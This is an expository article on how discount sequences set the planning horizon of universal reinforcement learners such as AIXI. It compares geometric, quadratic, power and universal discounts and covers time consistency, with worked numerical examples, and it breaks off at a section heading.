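# Geometric discounting and bounded total reward in universal agents: how far ahead the optimal agent plans

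## What is a universal agent, and why must it weigh rewards over time?

A universal agent is an idealised reinforcement learner. Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn to act by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. A universal agent starts out knowing nothing about its world except that some computer program describes it. It chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across all computable worlds, giving simpler worlds more weight. The standard example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists can use it to study what an agent ought to do given everything it has seen, if memory and computing time were unlimited, and can sometimes prove the answer.

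In the theory of universal agents, the agent usually has an unlimited life, so its rewards never stop, and an endless stream of rewards generally has no finite sum to maximise. The designer therefore has to decide how reward now compares with reward later (the agent's temporal preference), and this choice largely determines how far ahead the agent plans.

### The interaction model

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) divides the agent's interaction with its environment into cycles. In each cycle, the agent sends an action to the environment, which then returns a percept consisting of an observation and a reward. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts with the environment's signal instead, which changes the numbering but nothing of substance. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors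 and send data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and a human supervisor may supply the reward. There are finitely many possible actions and percepts, and each reward is a number between 0 and 1.

The history is the complete record of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that takes the whole history and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. An environment is a rule that takes the history and the newest action and gives a probability for each possible percept. In the universal theory, the next percept can depend on the whole history, whereas most work on reinforcement learning assumes that it depends only on the latest observation and action (a Markov decision process). As Hutter notes, this means that no situation ever recurs, because a complete history happens at most once in the agent's life. The agent therefore cannot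 simply keep a table of how each situation turned out.

A policy π and an environment ν together fix the probability of every history. Write a₁ for the first action, e₁ for the first percept, and so on. The probability of a two-cycle history is then

π(a₁) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂),

and longer histories add further factors in the same alternating pattern. The value of a policy in an environment is the reward it can expect there. To compute it for a life of m cycles, add up the rewards r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ along each possible history, multiply each total by the probability of its history, and sum the results.

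Legg and Hutter illustrate the model with a guessing game. In each cycle someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses the number of heads (0, 1 or 2) before they settle. A player who guesses right keeps the coins, a reward of 1 dollar, and a wrong guess earns nothing. The player is the agent, and the observation is how the coins land. With fair coins the chances of 0, 1 and 2 heads are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the policy "always guess 1" has a value of 50 over 100 cycles, against 25 for "always guess 2". If each coin instead comes up heads with probability p, two heads have probability p² and one head has probability 2p(1 − p). Guessing 2 is then better than guessing 1 when p² > 2p(1 − p), which means p exceeds 2/3. A player who knows p can work out the best guess this way. Otherwise the player has to learn p from the tosses, which requires some initial view of which values are likely.

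### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal mixture

Observations alone never determine what comes next. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule 2k, which gives 10 as the next number, but Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that also fits and gives 58. Nearly everyone answers 10, in line with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

Kolmogorov complexity turns "simplest" into a number. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal Turing machine print x and halt. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can simulate every other computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. No program for a long string without any pattern is much shorter than the string itself. Switching to another universal machine changes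 K by at most a constant, the length of a program with which one machine simulates the other. To extend the measure to environments, we list all the environments that programs can specify and define K(ν) as the complexity of ν's number in the list.

Each environment ν then gets the starting weight 2^(−K(ν)). Every extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment of 10 bits gets 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits gets about a millionth. The weights of the infinitely many environments sum to at most 1 because the theory uses a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another.

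The universal mixture, written ξ, is the weighted combination of all these environments. After a history h and an action a, it gives the percept e the probability

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a),

where the sum runs over all environments and w(ν | h) is the current weight of ν. When a percept arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that ν had given to that percept and divides by the probability that ξ had given to it. Environments that predicted well gain weight at the expense of those that predicted badly.

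Suppose, for illustration, that the agent in the coin game considers only two hypotheses, fair coins and coins with p = 0.9, and that the second takes 4 more bits to describe. The biased hypothesis then starts with 1/16 of the fair one's weight. Two heads have probability 0.81 under the biased hypothesis and 0.25 under the fair one, so each time both coins show heads, the ratio of the biased weight to the fair weight is multiplied by 3.24. The ratio rises from 0.0625 to 0.20 after one such cycle and to 0.66 after two. Guessing 2 has the higher expected reward once the ratio passes 0.25/0.63, or about 0.40. The agent should therefore switch its guess to 2 after both coins show heads twice in a row, even though it still considers fair coins more likely.

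When the agent applies the same updating to the full list of environments, the mixture's predictions converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities along the history that the agent's policy produces, provided the true environment has positive weight in the mixture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) restates this theorem of Blackwell and Dubins. The environment does not have to be stationary or repeat itself, but the theorem does not guarantee accurate predictions about actions the agent never tries.

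Some environments in the list may stop producing percepts, because the programs that generate them can halt or, as Meulemans and colleagues explain, loop forever without printing anything more. No general procedure can identify all such programs in advance (this is the halting problem), so the theory keeps them and uses semimeasures, which allow the probabilities of the possible next percepts to add up to less than 1, instead of ordinary probability measures, which require them to add up to exactly 1. If a semimeasure gives one percept 0.6, another 0.3 and all the rest 0, the missing 0.1 is the chance that no further percept ever comes. That missing probability contributes nothing in Leike's recursive formula for value, so an end to percepts counts the same as an endless run of zero rewards. The zero point of the reward scale therefore matters. Adding a positive constant to every reward doesn't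 change which policy is best if percepts never stop, but if they can stop, it makes stopping worse relative to continuing.

### AIXI

AIXI is the policy with the highest expected reward when percepts follow the universal mixture. For a life of m cycles one finds its actions by working backwards from the end. Let V(h) be the highest reward that the agent can expect after history h. Then

V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [r(e) + V(hae)],

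where r(e) is the reward contained in percept e, hae is the history h followed by action a and percept e, and V is 0 once cycle m is over. The formula takes a maximum over actions, which the agent controls, and a weighted average over percepts, which it does not. Written out in full it is a tree that branches at every action and every percept. With two actions and four percepts, looking 10 cycles ahead already means about a billion branches.

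The weights inside ξ change along each branch, so the calculation includes what the agent would learn. AIXI therefore has no separate rule for exploring. An action that yields little reward now but would reveal something useful scores well if the agent has enough of its lifetime left to use the knowledge.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI is optimal only on average. No other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments when simpler environments get more weight, but another agent may do better in a particular environment. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner points to twenty 10-dollar notes one after another and asks "Yes or No?" Answering "Yes" wins the note each time until the thirteenth, when he shoots anyone who says "Yes". A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and live.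 The average also depends on the universal machine that defines K. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, but this can matter a great deal, and Leike proves that AIXI misbehaves drastically for some choices of machine. AIXI is also incomputable, because K is.

Hutter presents AIXI as a theory without adjustable parameters, but simplicity does not determine the number m, and he treats choosing it as a separate problem.

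### Why the plain sum cannot rank policies

Hutter keeps m finite, rather than letting it grow without end and maximising the sum of all rewards, mainly because that limit might not exist. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 1 in every cycle and another earns 1/2. After n cycles the totals are n and n/2, so the first policy is better at every point. Yet both totals grow to infinity, and neither infinite total is greater than the other. An agent that only maximises the total therefore has no reason to prefer the first policy. For the same reason, it has no reason to start earning today rather than in a thousand years.

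The average reward per cycle does distinguish a steady reward of 1 from a steady reward of 1/2, but over an endless life it is unaffected by any finite stretch, so an agent that collects nothing for a million cycles and then 1 per cycle forever has the same long-run average as one that collects 1 from the start. The average may also never converge. If the reward is 1 for one cycle, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last, the average swings forever between about 1/3 and 2/3.

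Counting only the next reward does not solve the problem either. In Hutter's example, the environment is a series of chess games, with one move per cycle and a reward only for a win. An agent that maximises only the next reward would play very badly, because almost no move brings an immediate reward.

Keeping m finite restores a ranking, but the ranking then depends on m. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, at an average of 0.2, and earns 1 per cycle from then on. After 100 cycles, the first has about 90 and the second 36. If the first agent earns 0.9 from the start, the second catches up after n cycles, when 0.9n = 16 + (n − 80), which gives n = 640, and it stays ahead after that. Which agent is better depends on how much the later cycles matter. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that for tasks without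 an end, the trade-off between near and distant reward has no unique optimal solution, and someone has to choose a scheme.

### Discount sequences and the effective horizon

Leike gives the general form of such a scheme. A discount sequence assigns each cycle t a nonnegative weight γₜ, and the weights have a finite sum. The agent multiplies each reward by its cycle's weight before adding. Since no reward exceeds 1, the weighted total can never exceed the sum of the weights. Each weight depends only on the cycle, not on the agent's present age, so the reward of cycle 500, say, always counts the same relative to that of cycle 600.

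The remaining weight, written Γₜ, is the sum of the weights from the current cycle onwards:

Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + …

Dividing by it gives the normalised value of a policy at cycle t, which is the expected sum of the weighted rewards from t onwards as a share of the most that anyone could still collect:

V = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + … | history so far].

This number lies between 0 and 1 (Leike sets it to 0 if no weight remains). A constant reward of 1 now has value 1 and a constant reward of 1/2 has value 1/2 for any discount sequence, as long as some weight is left. Other comparisons depend on the sequence. In this example, the agent that explores for 80 cycles has the higher value at the start exactly when 0.2(Γ₁ − Γ₈₁) + Γ₈₁ > 0.9Γ₁. This simplifies to Γ₈₁/Γ₁ > 7/8, which means that more than seven eighths of the total weight must remain when exploration ends.

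Ratios of this kind also measure how far ahead an agent plans. Choose a small fraction ε. The effective horizon at cycle t, for that ε, is the smallest number of cycles k after which no more than the fraction ε of the remaining weight is left:

Hₜ(ε) = the smallest k with Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ ≤ ε.

If an agent lives for exactly 100 cycles and gives each one equal weight, its effective horizon at the first cycle is 95 cycles for ε = 0.05 and 50 for ε = 0.5. The horizon therefore has a definite value only once ε is given. At cycle 61, with 40 cycles left, the horizon for ε = 0.05 has shrunk to 38.

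Leike proves that leaving out all rewards beyond the effective horizon lowers the normalised value of any policy by at most ε, which is why the horizon is called effective. An agent therefore loses little by planning only that far. Let P be the best policy, and let Q be the best policy when only rewards within the horizon count. Within the horizon, Q collects at least as much as P, and at most ε of P's value lies beyond it, so Q's full value is at most ε below P's. Later rewards, however small their weight, still count in the optimal agent's calculation, and they decide between two actions with exactly the same value within the horizon.

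The theory has two standard ways to keep the total reward finite. Discounting multiplies each reward by the corresponding term of a discount sequence, usually the successive powers of a constant discount factor between 0 and 1. Bounding the total, which Legg and Hutter propose, leaves the rewards unweighted but allows only reward-summable environments, where the total never exceeds 1 whatever the agent does.

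## How does a geometric discount factor limit how far ahead an agent plans?

Geometric discounting sets all the weights with a single number, the discount factor γ. The reward in cycle t gets the weight γᵗ, so each cycle of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. In Legg and Hutter's example, where γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is 10 cycles away and just over 0.004 if it is 100 cycles away. As γ falls from near 1 toward 0, the agent goes from being patient to caring about little except the next reward.

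### The horizon formula

With these weights the remaining weight is a geometric series:

Γₜ = γᵗ + γᵗ⁺¹ + γᵗ⁺² + … = γᵗ/(1 − γ).

Moving k cycles ahead multiplies it by γᵏ, so Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ = γᵏ. The effective horizon for a fraction ε is therefore the smallest k with γᵏ ≤ ε. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln γ, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

H(ε) = ln ε / ln γ, rounded up to a whole number.

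The horizon does not depend on the cycle number t, so the agent looks equally far ahead at every age. The table gives the horizon for several discount factors.

| Discount factor γ | Cycles until half the weight is gone | Cycles until 99 percent is gone | 1/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 44 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 90 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 459 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 4,603 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 | 46,050 | 10,000 |

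The most commonly quoted figure is 1/(1 − γ), which Legg and Hutter call the effective horizon. They write that an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan further than about 20 cycles ahead. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, instead uses the point at which half the weight is gone, and puts the limit for the same agent at about 10 to 20 cycles. Rewards beyond either limit still matter. Since 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36, 36 percent of the remaining weight lies more than 20 cycles ahead. For any γ close to 1, the share beyond 1/(1 − γ) cycles is about 37 percent (1/e). An agent with γ = 0.95 that ignored everything after 20 cycles could lose up to 36 percent of the highest possible value, whereas one that ignored everything after 90 cycles would lose at most 1 percent.

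### The two agents again

Legg and Hutter's two agents show what such a horizon does to a choice. With geometric weights, the normalised value of the steady agent, which always earns 0.9, is 0.9 for any γ. That of the exploring agent, which earns 0.2 for 80 cycles and then 1, is

0.2 · (1 − γ⁸⁰) + 1 · γ⁸⁰ = 0.2 + 0.8γ⁸⁰.

At γ = 0.95, only 1.7 percent of the weight is left after 80 cycles, so the exploring agent's value is about 0.21. The two agents' values are equal when γ⁸⁰ = 7/8, or γ ≈ 0.9983, and the exploring agent's value is higher than the steady agent's only above that factor. At the point of equality, 1/(1 − γ) is about 600 cycles, close to the 640 that the exploring agent needs to catch up without discounting.

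At these rates, an agent with γ = 0.95 would accept an exploration of at most 2 cycles. Exploring for n cycles has value 0.2 + 0.8γⁿ, which exceeds 0.9 only while γⁿ > 7/8. The limit is much less than 20 because exploring gives up 0.7 per cycle and later earns only 0.1 more per cycle than the steady income. If the steady agent earned 0.5 instead of 0.9, the limit would be 19 cycles. The longest exploration the agent will accept therefore depends on the size of the gain as well as on γ.

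A geometric discount factor makes the agent plan equally far ahead at any age. An agent that turns down 80 cycles of exploration in its first cycle will also turn them down in cycle 100,000 if it faces the same choice with the same beliefs. This is one way it can get stuck on a worse option.

### Myopia depends on what is on offer now

An agent is effectively myopic if rewards beyond a short span have too little weight to change its choices. Whether a given weight is too small depends on the alternative. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.95 can have either a reward of 0.1 now or a reward of 1 after k cycles. It waits if 0.95ᵏ > 0.1, and since ln 0.1/ln 0.95 is about 44.9, it waits for at most 44 cycles. If it would get no reward by not waiting, it waits however long it takes, because 0.95ᵏ is always greater than 0.

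A single game of chess, with a reward of 1 for winning and no other rewards, is close to this second case. The agent gains nothing by giving up a distant win, so it plays to win even if the game will last 60 moves. But discounting makes it impatient. Delaying a win by 40 moves multiplies its value by 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13, so the agent prefers a gamble with a 14 percent chance of winning in 20 moves to a certain win in 60.

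A universal agent's mixture contains so many environments that a distant reward usually competes with others. Suppose, ignoring all other environments, that one gives a reward of 1 after 1,000 cycles if the agent now takes action a, and that a second, more complex one gives a reward of 1 immediately for action b. At γ = 0.95, a delay of 1,000 cycles multiplies a reward by about 5 × 10⁻²³, or 2⁻⁷⁴. The agent therefore chooses b unless the second environment's weight is less than 2⁻⁷⁴ of the first one's. At the start of the agent's life, the second environment can take up to 73 bits more to describe and still decide the choice. Each further 13.5 cycles of delay reduces the distant reward's influence as much as one extra bit of complexity would. So a distant reward that would decide the agent's action if it had no competition can lose to a near reward that is quite implausible.

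### Tasks that outrun the horizon

Legg and Hutter reject geometric discounting for their definition of intelligence because, for every horizon, some task needs a longer one. For example, a horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. This example better describes an agent that ignores everything after its fifth move than one with geometric weights, which may still aim for a distant win, as the single chess game shows. The objection still holds when the agent must choose between a nearer reward and a distant one. Suppose the agent can either take 0.1 now, which ends the task, or decline and receive 1 after n cycles. With γ = 0.95, it takes the 0.1 once n reaches 45, and with γ = 0.9999, once n reaches 23,025. Every other factor below 1 also has a limit.

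A designer can't offset the discount by making late rewards larger. To count as much as a reward of 1 now, a reward n cycles away would have to be 1/γⁿ, but the theory allows no reward above 1. Tasks with long-delayed rewards are also simple enough to matter under the universal mixture. Describing one takes a short fixed program plus the number n, which needs only about log₂ n bits and a smaller extra term. Lengthening the delay from a thousand cycles to a million adds roughly 10 bits.

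How serious the objection is depends on what the discount factor is for. An agent that takes 0.1 now instead of 1 in 45 cycles has made the right choice by the standard of discounted value, and a designer who cares mostly about the next few dozen cycles has no reason to object. The choice is a mistake only by a standard that gives later rewards more weight. Legg and Hutter have such a standard in mind, since they want to measure how well an agent does across all kinds of tasks. They also want a single definition of intelligence, but geometric discounting gives a different one for each value of γ, which in their view leaves open how to weigh near rewards against distant ones.

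### Taking the discount factor close to 1

An obvious reply is to choose a γ so close to 1 that the horizon exceeds any task of practical interest. Hutter agrees that the defect shrinks as γ approaches 1. It never disappears, however, and someone still has to pick γ in advance. "Close to 1" is also a vague instruction. As the table shows, each additional 9 in the discount factor makes the horizon about ten times longer. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless reward by more than 10 percent. (This is the value before normalisation, which rises from 100 to about 111 times the reward.)

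The designer might instead start with a low γ and raise it as the agent gets older, but Hutter notes that this makes the agent's choices inconsistent. Suppose the agent uses γ = 0.9 for its first 99 cycles and 0.99 after that, and must choose between a reward of 0.5 in cycle 100 and one of 0.54 in cycle 101. In cycle 1 it plans to take the 0.5, because a cycle's delay reduces the value of 0.54 to 0.486. In cycle 100 the same delay reduces it only to 0.535, so the agent chooses the 0.54 instead. A discount sequence fixed from the start can make the horizon grow without such reversals, but its weights aren't geometric.

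A third idea is to avoid choosing any particular γ by letting it tend to 1 and using the policy that results. Hutter warns that this limiting policy can perform very poorly. An environment from Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, shows how. The agent receives nothing until it decides to collect, and after waiting t cycles it can collect a single reward of (t + 1)/(t + 2). It would get 1/2 at once, 2/3 after one cycle, 3/4 after two, and so on. The discounted value of waiting t cycles is

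γᵗ · (t + 1)/(t + 2).

One more cycle of waiting is worth it if γ(t + 2)/(t + 3) > (t + 1)/(t + 2). Since (t + 1)(t + 3) = (t + 2)² − 1, this is the same as 1 − γ < 1/(t + 2)², or

t + 2 < 1/√(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.95 the right-hand side is about 4.5, so the agent collects after 3 cycles and gets 0.8. At γ = 0.999 it waits 30 cycles for a reward of about 0.97, and at γ = 0.99999 it waits 315 cycles for about 0.997. Each of these agents does well, but for any given cycle, an agent with γ close enough to 1 is still waiting. The limiting policy therefore waits in every cycle and never collects. Hutter describes nearly the same failure for agents that do not discount but have a finite lifetime m. Their best plan is to collect in the last cycle, so in the limit as m goes to infinity, they never collect.

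This example shows that taking the limit as γ approaches 1 does not remove the need to choose γ. It is no argument against γ = 0.99999, with which the agent gets almost all the available reward. Hutter adds that most work on this limit assumes an ergodic Markov decision process, roughly one in which the agent can always get from any situation back to any other. In other environments, the value may not converge. Universal agents have to deal with every kind of computable environment, including those with irreversible damage, as in Hutter's example of losing an arm.

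### The case for a constant factor

The usual justification for geometric weights, despite these drawbacks, is time consistency, which means that the plan an agent judges best now will still seem best to it when the time comes to carry it out. Lattimore and Hutter cite research in which many people were inconsistent. They preferred 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but 30 days later they preferred 100 dollars that day to 110 the next.

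Changing plans like this can leave an agent with no reward. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in the waiting environment, with an agent that weighs the current and next rewards equally and ignores all later ones. In the first cycle it can collect 1/2 or wait one cycle for 2/3, so it waits. In the second it can collect 2/3 or wait for 3/4, so it waits again. It keeps waiting forever and gets nothing. This is also what happens under the limiting policy, but for a different reason, because this agent always intends to collect in the next cycle and then changes its plan. Lattimore and Hutter remark that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth but seldom have serious problems of this kind, presumably because few strategic games have a similar reward structure.

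The agent in this example uses a sliding discount, meaning that it applies the same weights to the same delays at every age. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that the only time-consistent sliding discount is the geometric one, and Lattimore and Hutter prove a version for agents that act in separate cycles. Let dₜ be the weight the agent gives to cycle t when it is in cycle 1. In cycle 2, the sliding rule gives cycle t + 1 the weight dₜ, because the delay is the same. The agent's plans stay the same in every environment only if its new weights are proportional to its old ones, so dₜ = α · dₜ₊₁ for a constant α. Each weight is then the same fraction of the one before it, which is geometric discounting with γ = 1/α. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that if the weights change only slightly from one cycle to the next, as they might through rounding errors, the agent loses correspondingly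 little by changing its plans.

A universal agent's discount weights belong to particular cycles, so any discount sequence is time-consistent, not only a geometric one. Only geometric weights also ensure that shifting two options by the same number of cycles leaves the agent's preference between them unchanged. An agent with γ = 0.95 that prefers a reward of 1 in cycle 11 to 0.5 in cycle 1 also prefers 1 in cycle 1,011 to 0.5 in cycle 1,001. This seems a reasonable requirement if the agent's age should not affect its choices. However, geometric weights also keep the effective horizon constant, so a designer who wants preferences that do not depend on age must accept a horizon that never grows. No other weights keep the horizon the same at every age for every ε, because that requires the ratios Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ to be the same at every t.

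Lattimore and Hutter mention two further justifications. One is that a constant factor models a fixed interest rate, which at γ = 0.95 would be about 5.3 percent per cycle. The other is that the agent dies with probability 1 − γ in each cycle and does not care what happens afterwards. Its chance of surviving k cycles is then γᵏ, and its expected lifetime is 1/(1 − γ) cycles, which at γ = 0.95 is the often quoted 20 cycles. However, a universal agent's mixture already includes environments in which percepts may stop, so a discount for the risk of death could count that risk twice. A constant risk of death is also a specific assumption about the world, which the agent is supposed to learn about from experience.

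Geometric discounting is also easy to work with. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) argues that economists chose it as their standard discount function for this reason, and that it follows neither from rationality nor from observed human behaviour. Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937, stressed that his assumptions were arbitrary.

### Axioms that let the factor vary

If convenience is not enough, one can ask which discounting rule follows from general principles of rational choice. Pitis starts from seven axioms. Four are a standard set from the theory of expected utility, and imply that the agent ranks its prospects by expected utility. Of the remaining axioms, one tells the agent to ignore differences between policies that never affect what happens. Another, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank its future plans in the same way just before and just after it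 takes an action. The last says that what happens in the very distant future makes ever less difference. From these Pitis derives a recursion that we can write as

U(s, a) = R(s, a) + g(s, a) · E[U(next state)],

where U is the utility of taking action a in state s and then following a given plan, R is a reward, and g takes the place of γ. The axioms do not make g constant. It can depend on the state and the action, and it can even exceed 1 at times, as long as there is discounting in the long run.

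A constant discount factor can't represent some preferences that seem rational. Consider an agent that walks forever along the side of a cliff, on a low, middle or high path, and can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Pitis assigns a utility of 100 to staying on the low path, 0 to staying on the middle path and 50 to staying on the high path, and also assigns utilities to several routes that switch paths. No reward for each path combined with a constant γ below 1 can reproduce these utilities. At γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the best routes give the high path a utility of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. This happens because, with a constant factor, the utility lost by staying on a path forever instead of leaving at the best moment is always 1/(1 − γ) times the utility lost by staying one cycle too long, so preferences about short delays determine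 preferences about endless ones.

This may matter little in practice, because Pitis also proves that for any γ below 1 there are rewards that make the same policy optimal and give it the right value. But to find these rewards, the designer must already know the utility of acting optimally from every state. The rewards may still rank the other policies wrongly, which matters for any agent that fails to find the optimal one.

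Earlier theorists derived the same recursion with a factor of at most 1. They argued that if the factor for some action exceeded 1, repeating that action indefinitely before a fixed continuation would make the utility grow without bound. Pitis replies that the repetition may be impossible. For example, a chess program doesn't need to evaluate a game in which White plays the same pawn move forever.

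Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, keep the factor between 0 and 1 but do not require it to be constant. They study the claim, due to Richard Sutton, that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Besides the axioms of expected utility they need just one more, which they call Temporal γ-Indifference. Let A and B be two possible futures, and let t be a transition, meaning one observation and the action that follows it. The axiom requires that placing t before both futures multiplies the difference between their utilities by a factor γ(t):

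u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

Preferences provably satisfy these axioms exactly when utility is a sum of rewards discounted by a factor that can vary between transitions, where each reward depends only on the latest transition. Geometric discounting is the special case in which every transition has the same factor below 1. If the factor is always 1, the agent maximises the plain sum of rewards. If it keeps returning to 0, the task splits into separate episodes. The axioms allow all three cases, and the agent's goals determine which applies.

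If an agent plays a series of chess games with a discount factor of 1 between moves within a game and 0.95 between one game and the next, it has no reason to prefer a win in 20 moves to a win in 60. Half its weight lies beyond the next 13 or 14 games, so its horizon in cycles depends on how long those games last.

A universal agent would not need a varying discount factor if its rewards depended on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues observe that one can define the reward for each transition as the change in utility it brings, and that the axioms of expected utility then suffice. With a factor of 1, these rewards add up to the utility of the history so far, so their total stays between 0 and 1 if utility does.

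## Can a discount let the agent's horizon grow with its age?

Geometric weights fall by the same proportion in every cycle, so the agent's horizon never changes. If that proportion shrinks with each cycle, the horizon grows. This need not make the agent change its plans, because each weight belongs to a particular cycle, counted from the start of the agent's life.

Hutter recommends the quadratic sequence, which gives cycle k a weight of 1/k². His worked examples use 1/(k(k+1)), which behaves almost identically and is easier to sum. Its first weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/20.

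### A horizon equal to the agent's age

Each of these weights is a difference of two fractions:

1/(k(k+1)) = 1/k − 1/(k+1).

When we add them from cycle k onwards, every fraction except the first cancels against the next term:

Γₖ = (1/k − 1/(k+1)) + (1/(k+1) − 1/(k+2)) + … = 1/k.

After h more cycles the remaining weight is 1/(k+h), so the share left is k/(k+h). This share is one half when h = k, so the half-weight horizon (the effective horizon for ε = 1/2) equals the agent's age. It is 10 cycles in cycle 10 and 1,000 cycles in cycle 1,000. The horizon that covers 99 percent of the weight is 99 times the age.

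The ratio of the next reward's weight to the current one's measures how patient the agent is. In cycle k this ratio is k/(k+2), which is 1/3 in cycle 1, 0.95 in cycle 38 and 0.998 in cycle 1,000. So in cycle 38 the agent discounts the next reward exactly as much as a geometric agent with γ = 0.95 does, and after that it is more patient than the geometric agent.

In the earlier choice between 0.1 now and 1 after n cycles, an agent with γ = 0.95 waits for at most 44 cycles, whatever its age. With quadratic weights, the agent waits if k(k+1)/((k+n)(k+n+1)) > 0.1, which allows a wait of 2 cycles in cycle 1, 217 in cycle 100 and 2,163 in cycle 1,000. The agent also accepts longer exploration as it ages. Exploring for n cycles at 0.2 and earning 1 afterwards is better than a steady 0.9 when k/(k+n) > 7/8, or n < k/7. The agent turns down 80 cycles of exploration up to cycle 560 and accepts them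 from cycle 561.

A horizon that grows with age partly answers Legg and Hutter's objection that every horizon is too short for some task. With quadratic weights, any given task fits within the horizon once the agent is old enough. But this doesn't help if the agent meets the task earlier. For example, an agent that must choose in cycle 1 between an immediate reward of 0.1 and a reward of 1 in cycle 11 takes the 0.1, and it doesn't get to choose again when it is older.

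Growing patience also doesn't lead to endless waiting. In the environment where waiting t cycles raises a single reward to (t+1)/(t+2), suppose that the agent can first collect in cycle s. One more cycle of waiting is worth it only if

(t+1)(t+3) < (s+t)/2.

If s = 1, the agent collects 1/2 immediately. If s = 1,000, it waits 21 cycles and collects 22/23, or about 0.96. The left side grows like t² and the right side like t, so for any s the agent eventually stops waiting.

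### Faster and slower growth

Quadratic weights are one of many choices, and the table compares six kinds of discount sequence. Hutter gives the entries for the first five, and those for the sixth follow from an argument below.

| Discount | Weight of cycle k | Remaining weight | Half-weight horizon in cycle k | In cycle 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | 1 up to cycle m, then 0 | m − k + 1 | (m − k + 1)/2 | 4,501 if m = 10,000 |
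| Geometric | γᵏ | γᵏ/(1 − γ) | ln 2/ln(1/γ) | 14 if γ = 0.95 |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k+1)) | 1/k | k | 1,000 |
| Power | 1/k^β, with β > 1 | about 1/((β − 1)k^(β−1)) | about (2^(1/(β−1)) − 1) · k | about 3,000 if β = 1.5 |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln² k), from k = 2 | about 1/ln k | about k² | about 1 million |
| Universal | 2^(−K(k)) | incomputable | no computable upper bound | depends on the universal machine |

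If an agent has a finite lifetime m, its horizon shrinks as it ages. The designer can postpone this problem by making m enormous, and Hutter suggests 2^(2^16) as an example of a very large number that is simple to describe. He was unsure whether the exact choice would then matter little or turn out to be a central problem for planning. It matters a great deal in the waiting environment, because an agent with lifetime m waits until its last cycle to collect its reward.

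With power weights, the horizon is proportional to the agent's age, and the exponent β sets the ratio. The half-weight horizon is about 0.41 times the agent's age for β = 3, equal to it for β = 2, and 1,023 times as long for β = 1.1. Weights that decay more slowly than geometric weights but faster than power weights make the horizon grow more slowly than age. For example, with the weights e^(−√k)/√k, the total weight remaining at cycle k is about 2e^(−√k). It halves after about 1.4√k cycles, so the half-weight horizon at cycle 1,000 is about 44 cycles.

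### Universal weights

The universal discount gives cycle k the weight 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number k. The weights add up to at most 1, for the same reason that the weights of environments in the universal mixture do. They do not fall steadily as k grows, because a number like 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has a very short description, so its cycle gets far more weight than most of the cycles around it.

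Because simple numbers occur among even the largest, much of the weight lies extremely far away. In fact no computable function f can bound the half-weight horizon at every age. Suppose one did. We could then compute a sequence of cycles by starting at t₁ = 1 and repeatedly moving ahead by the bound:

tₙ₊₁ = tₙ + f(tₙ).

Each move covers at least a full half-weight horizon, so it at least halves the remaining weight. Since the total weight is at most 1, the weight remaining from cycle tₙ on is at most 2^(−(n−1)).

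But cycle tₙ has more weight than that. A program can print tₙ if it contains the program for f and the number n, and n takes only about log₂ n bits, plus a smaller term to mark where the number ends. The complexity of tₙ is therefore at most about log₂ n plus a constant, and its weight is at least roughly 1/n, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. For large n this is far greater than 2^(−(n−1)), the assumed bound on the remaining weight. That is a contradiction, because the remaining weight includes the weight of tₙ. For n = 1,000, the assumed bound is 2^(−999), but describing t₁₀₀₀ takes fewer than 20 bits beyond the fixed length of the program.

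The universal horizon therefore exceeds any given computable function at infinitely many ages. (If it did so at only finitely many, we could raise the function at those ages and get a computable bound that holds everywhere.) It may not exceed the function at every age. Just before an unusually simple number, the horizon may be much shorter, because that number's cycle can hold much of the remaining weight. The weights are also incomputable, so an agent that has to run on a computer can't use the universal discount. This is no new obstacle for AIXI, which is already incomputable.

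### When changing weights keep plans consistent
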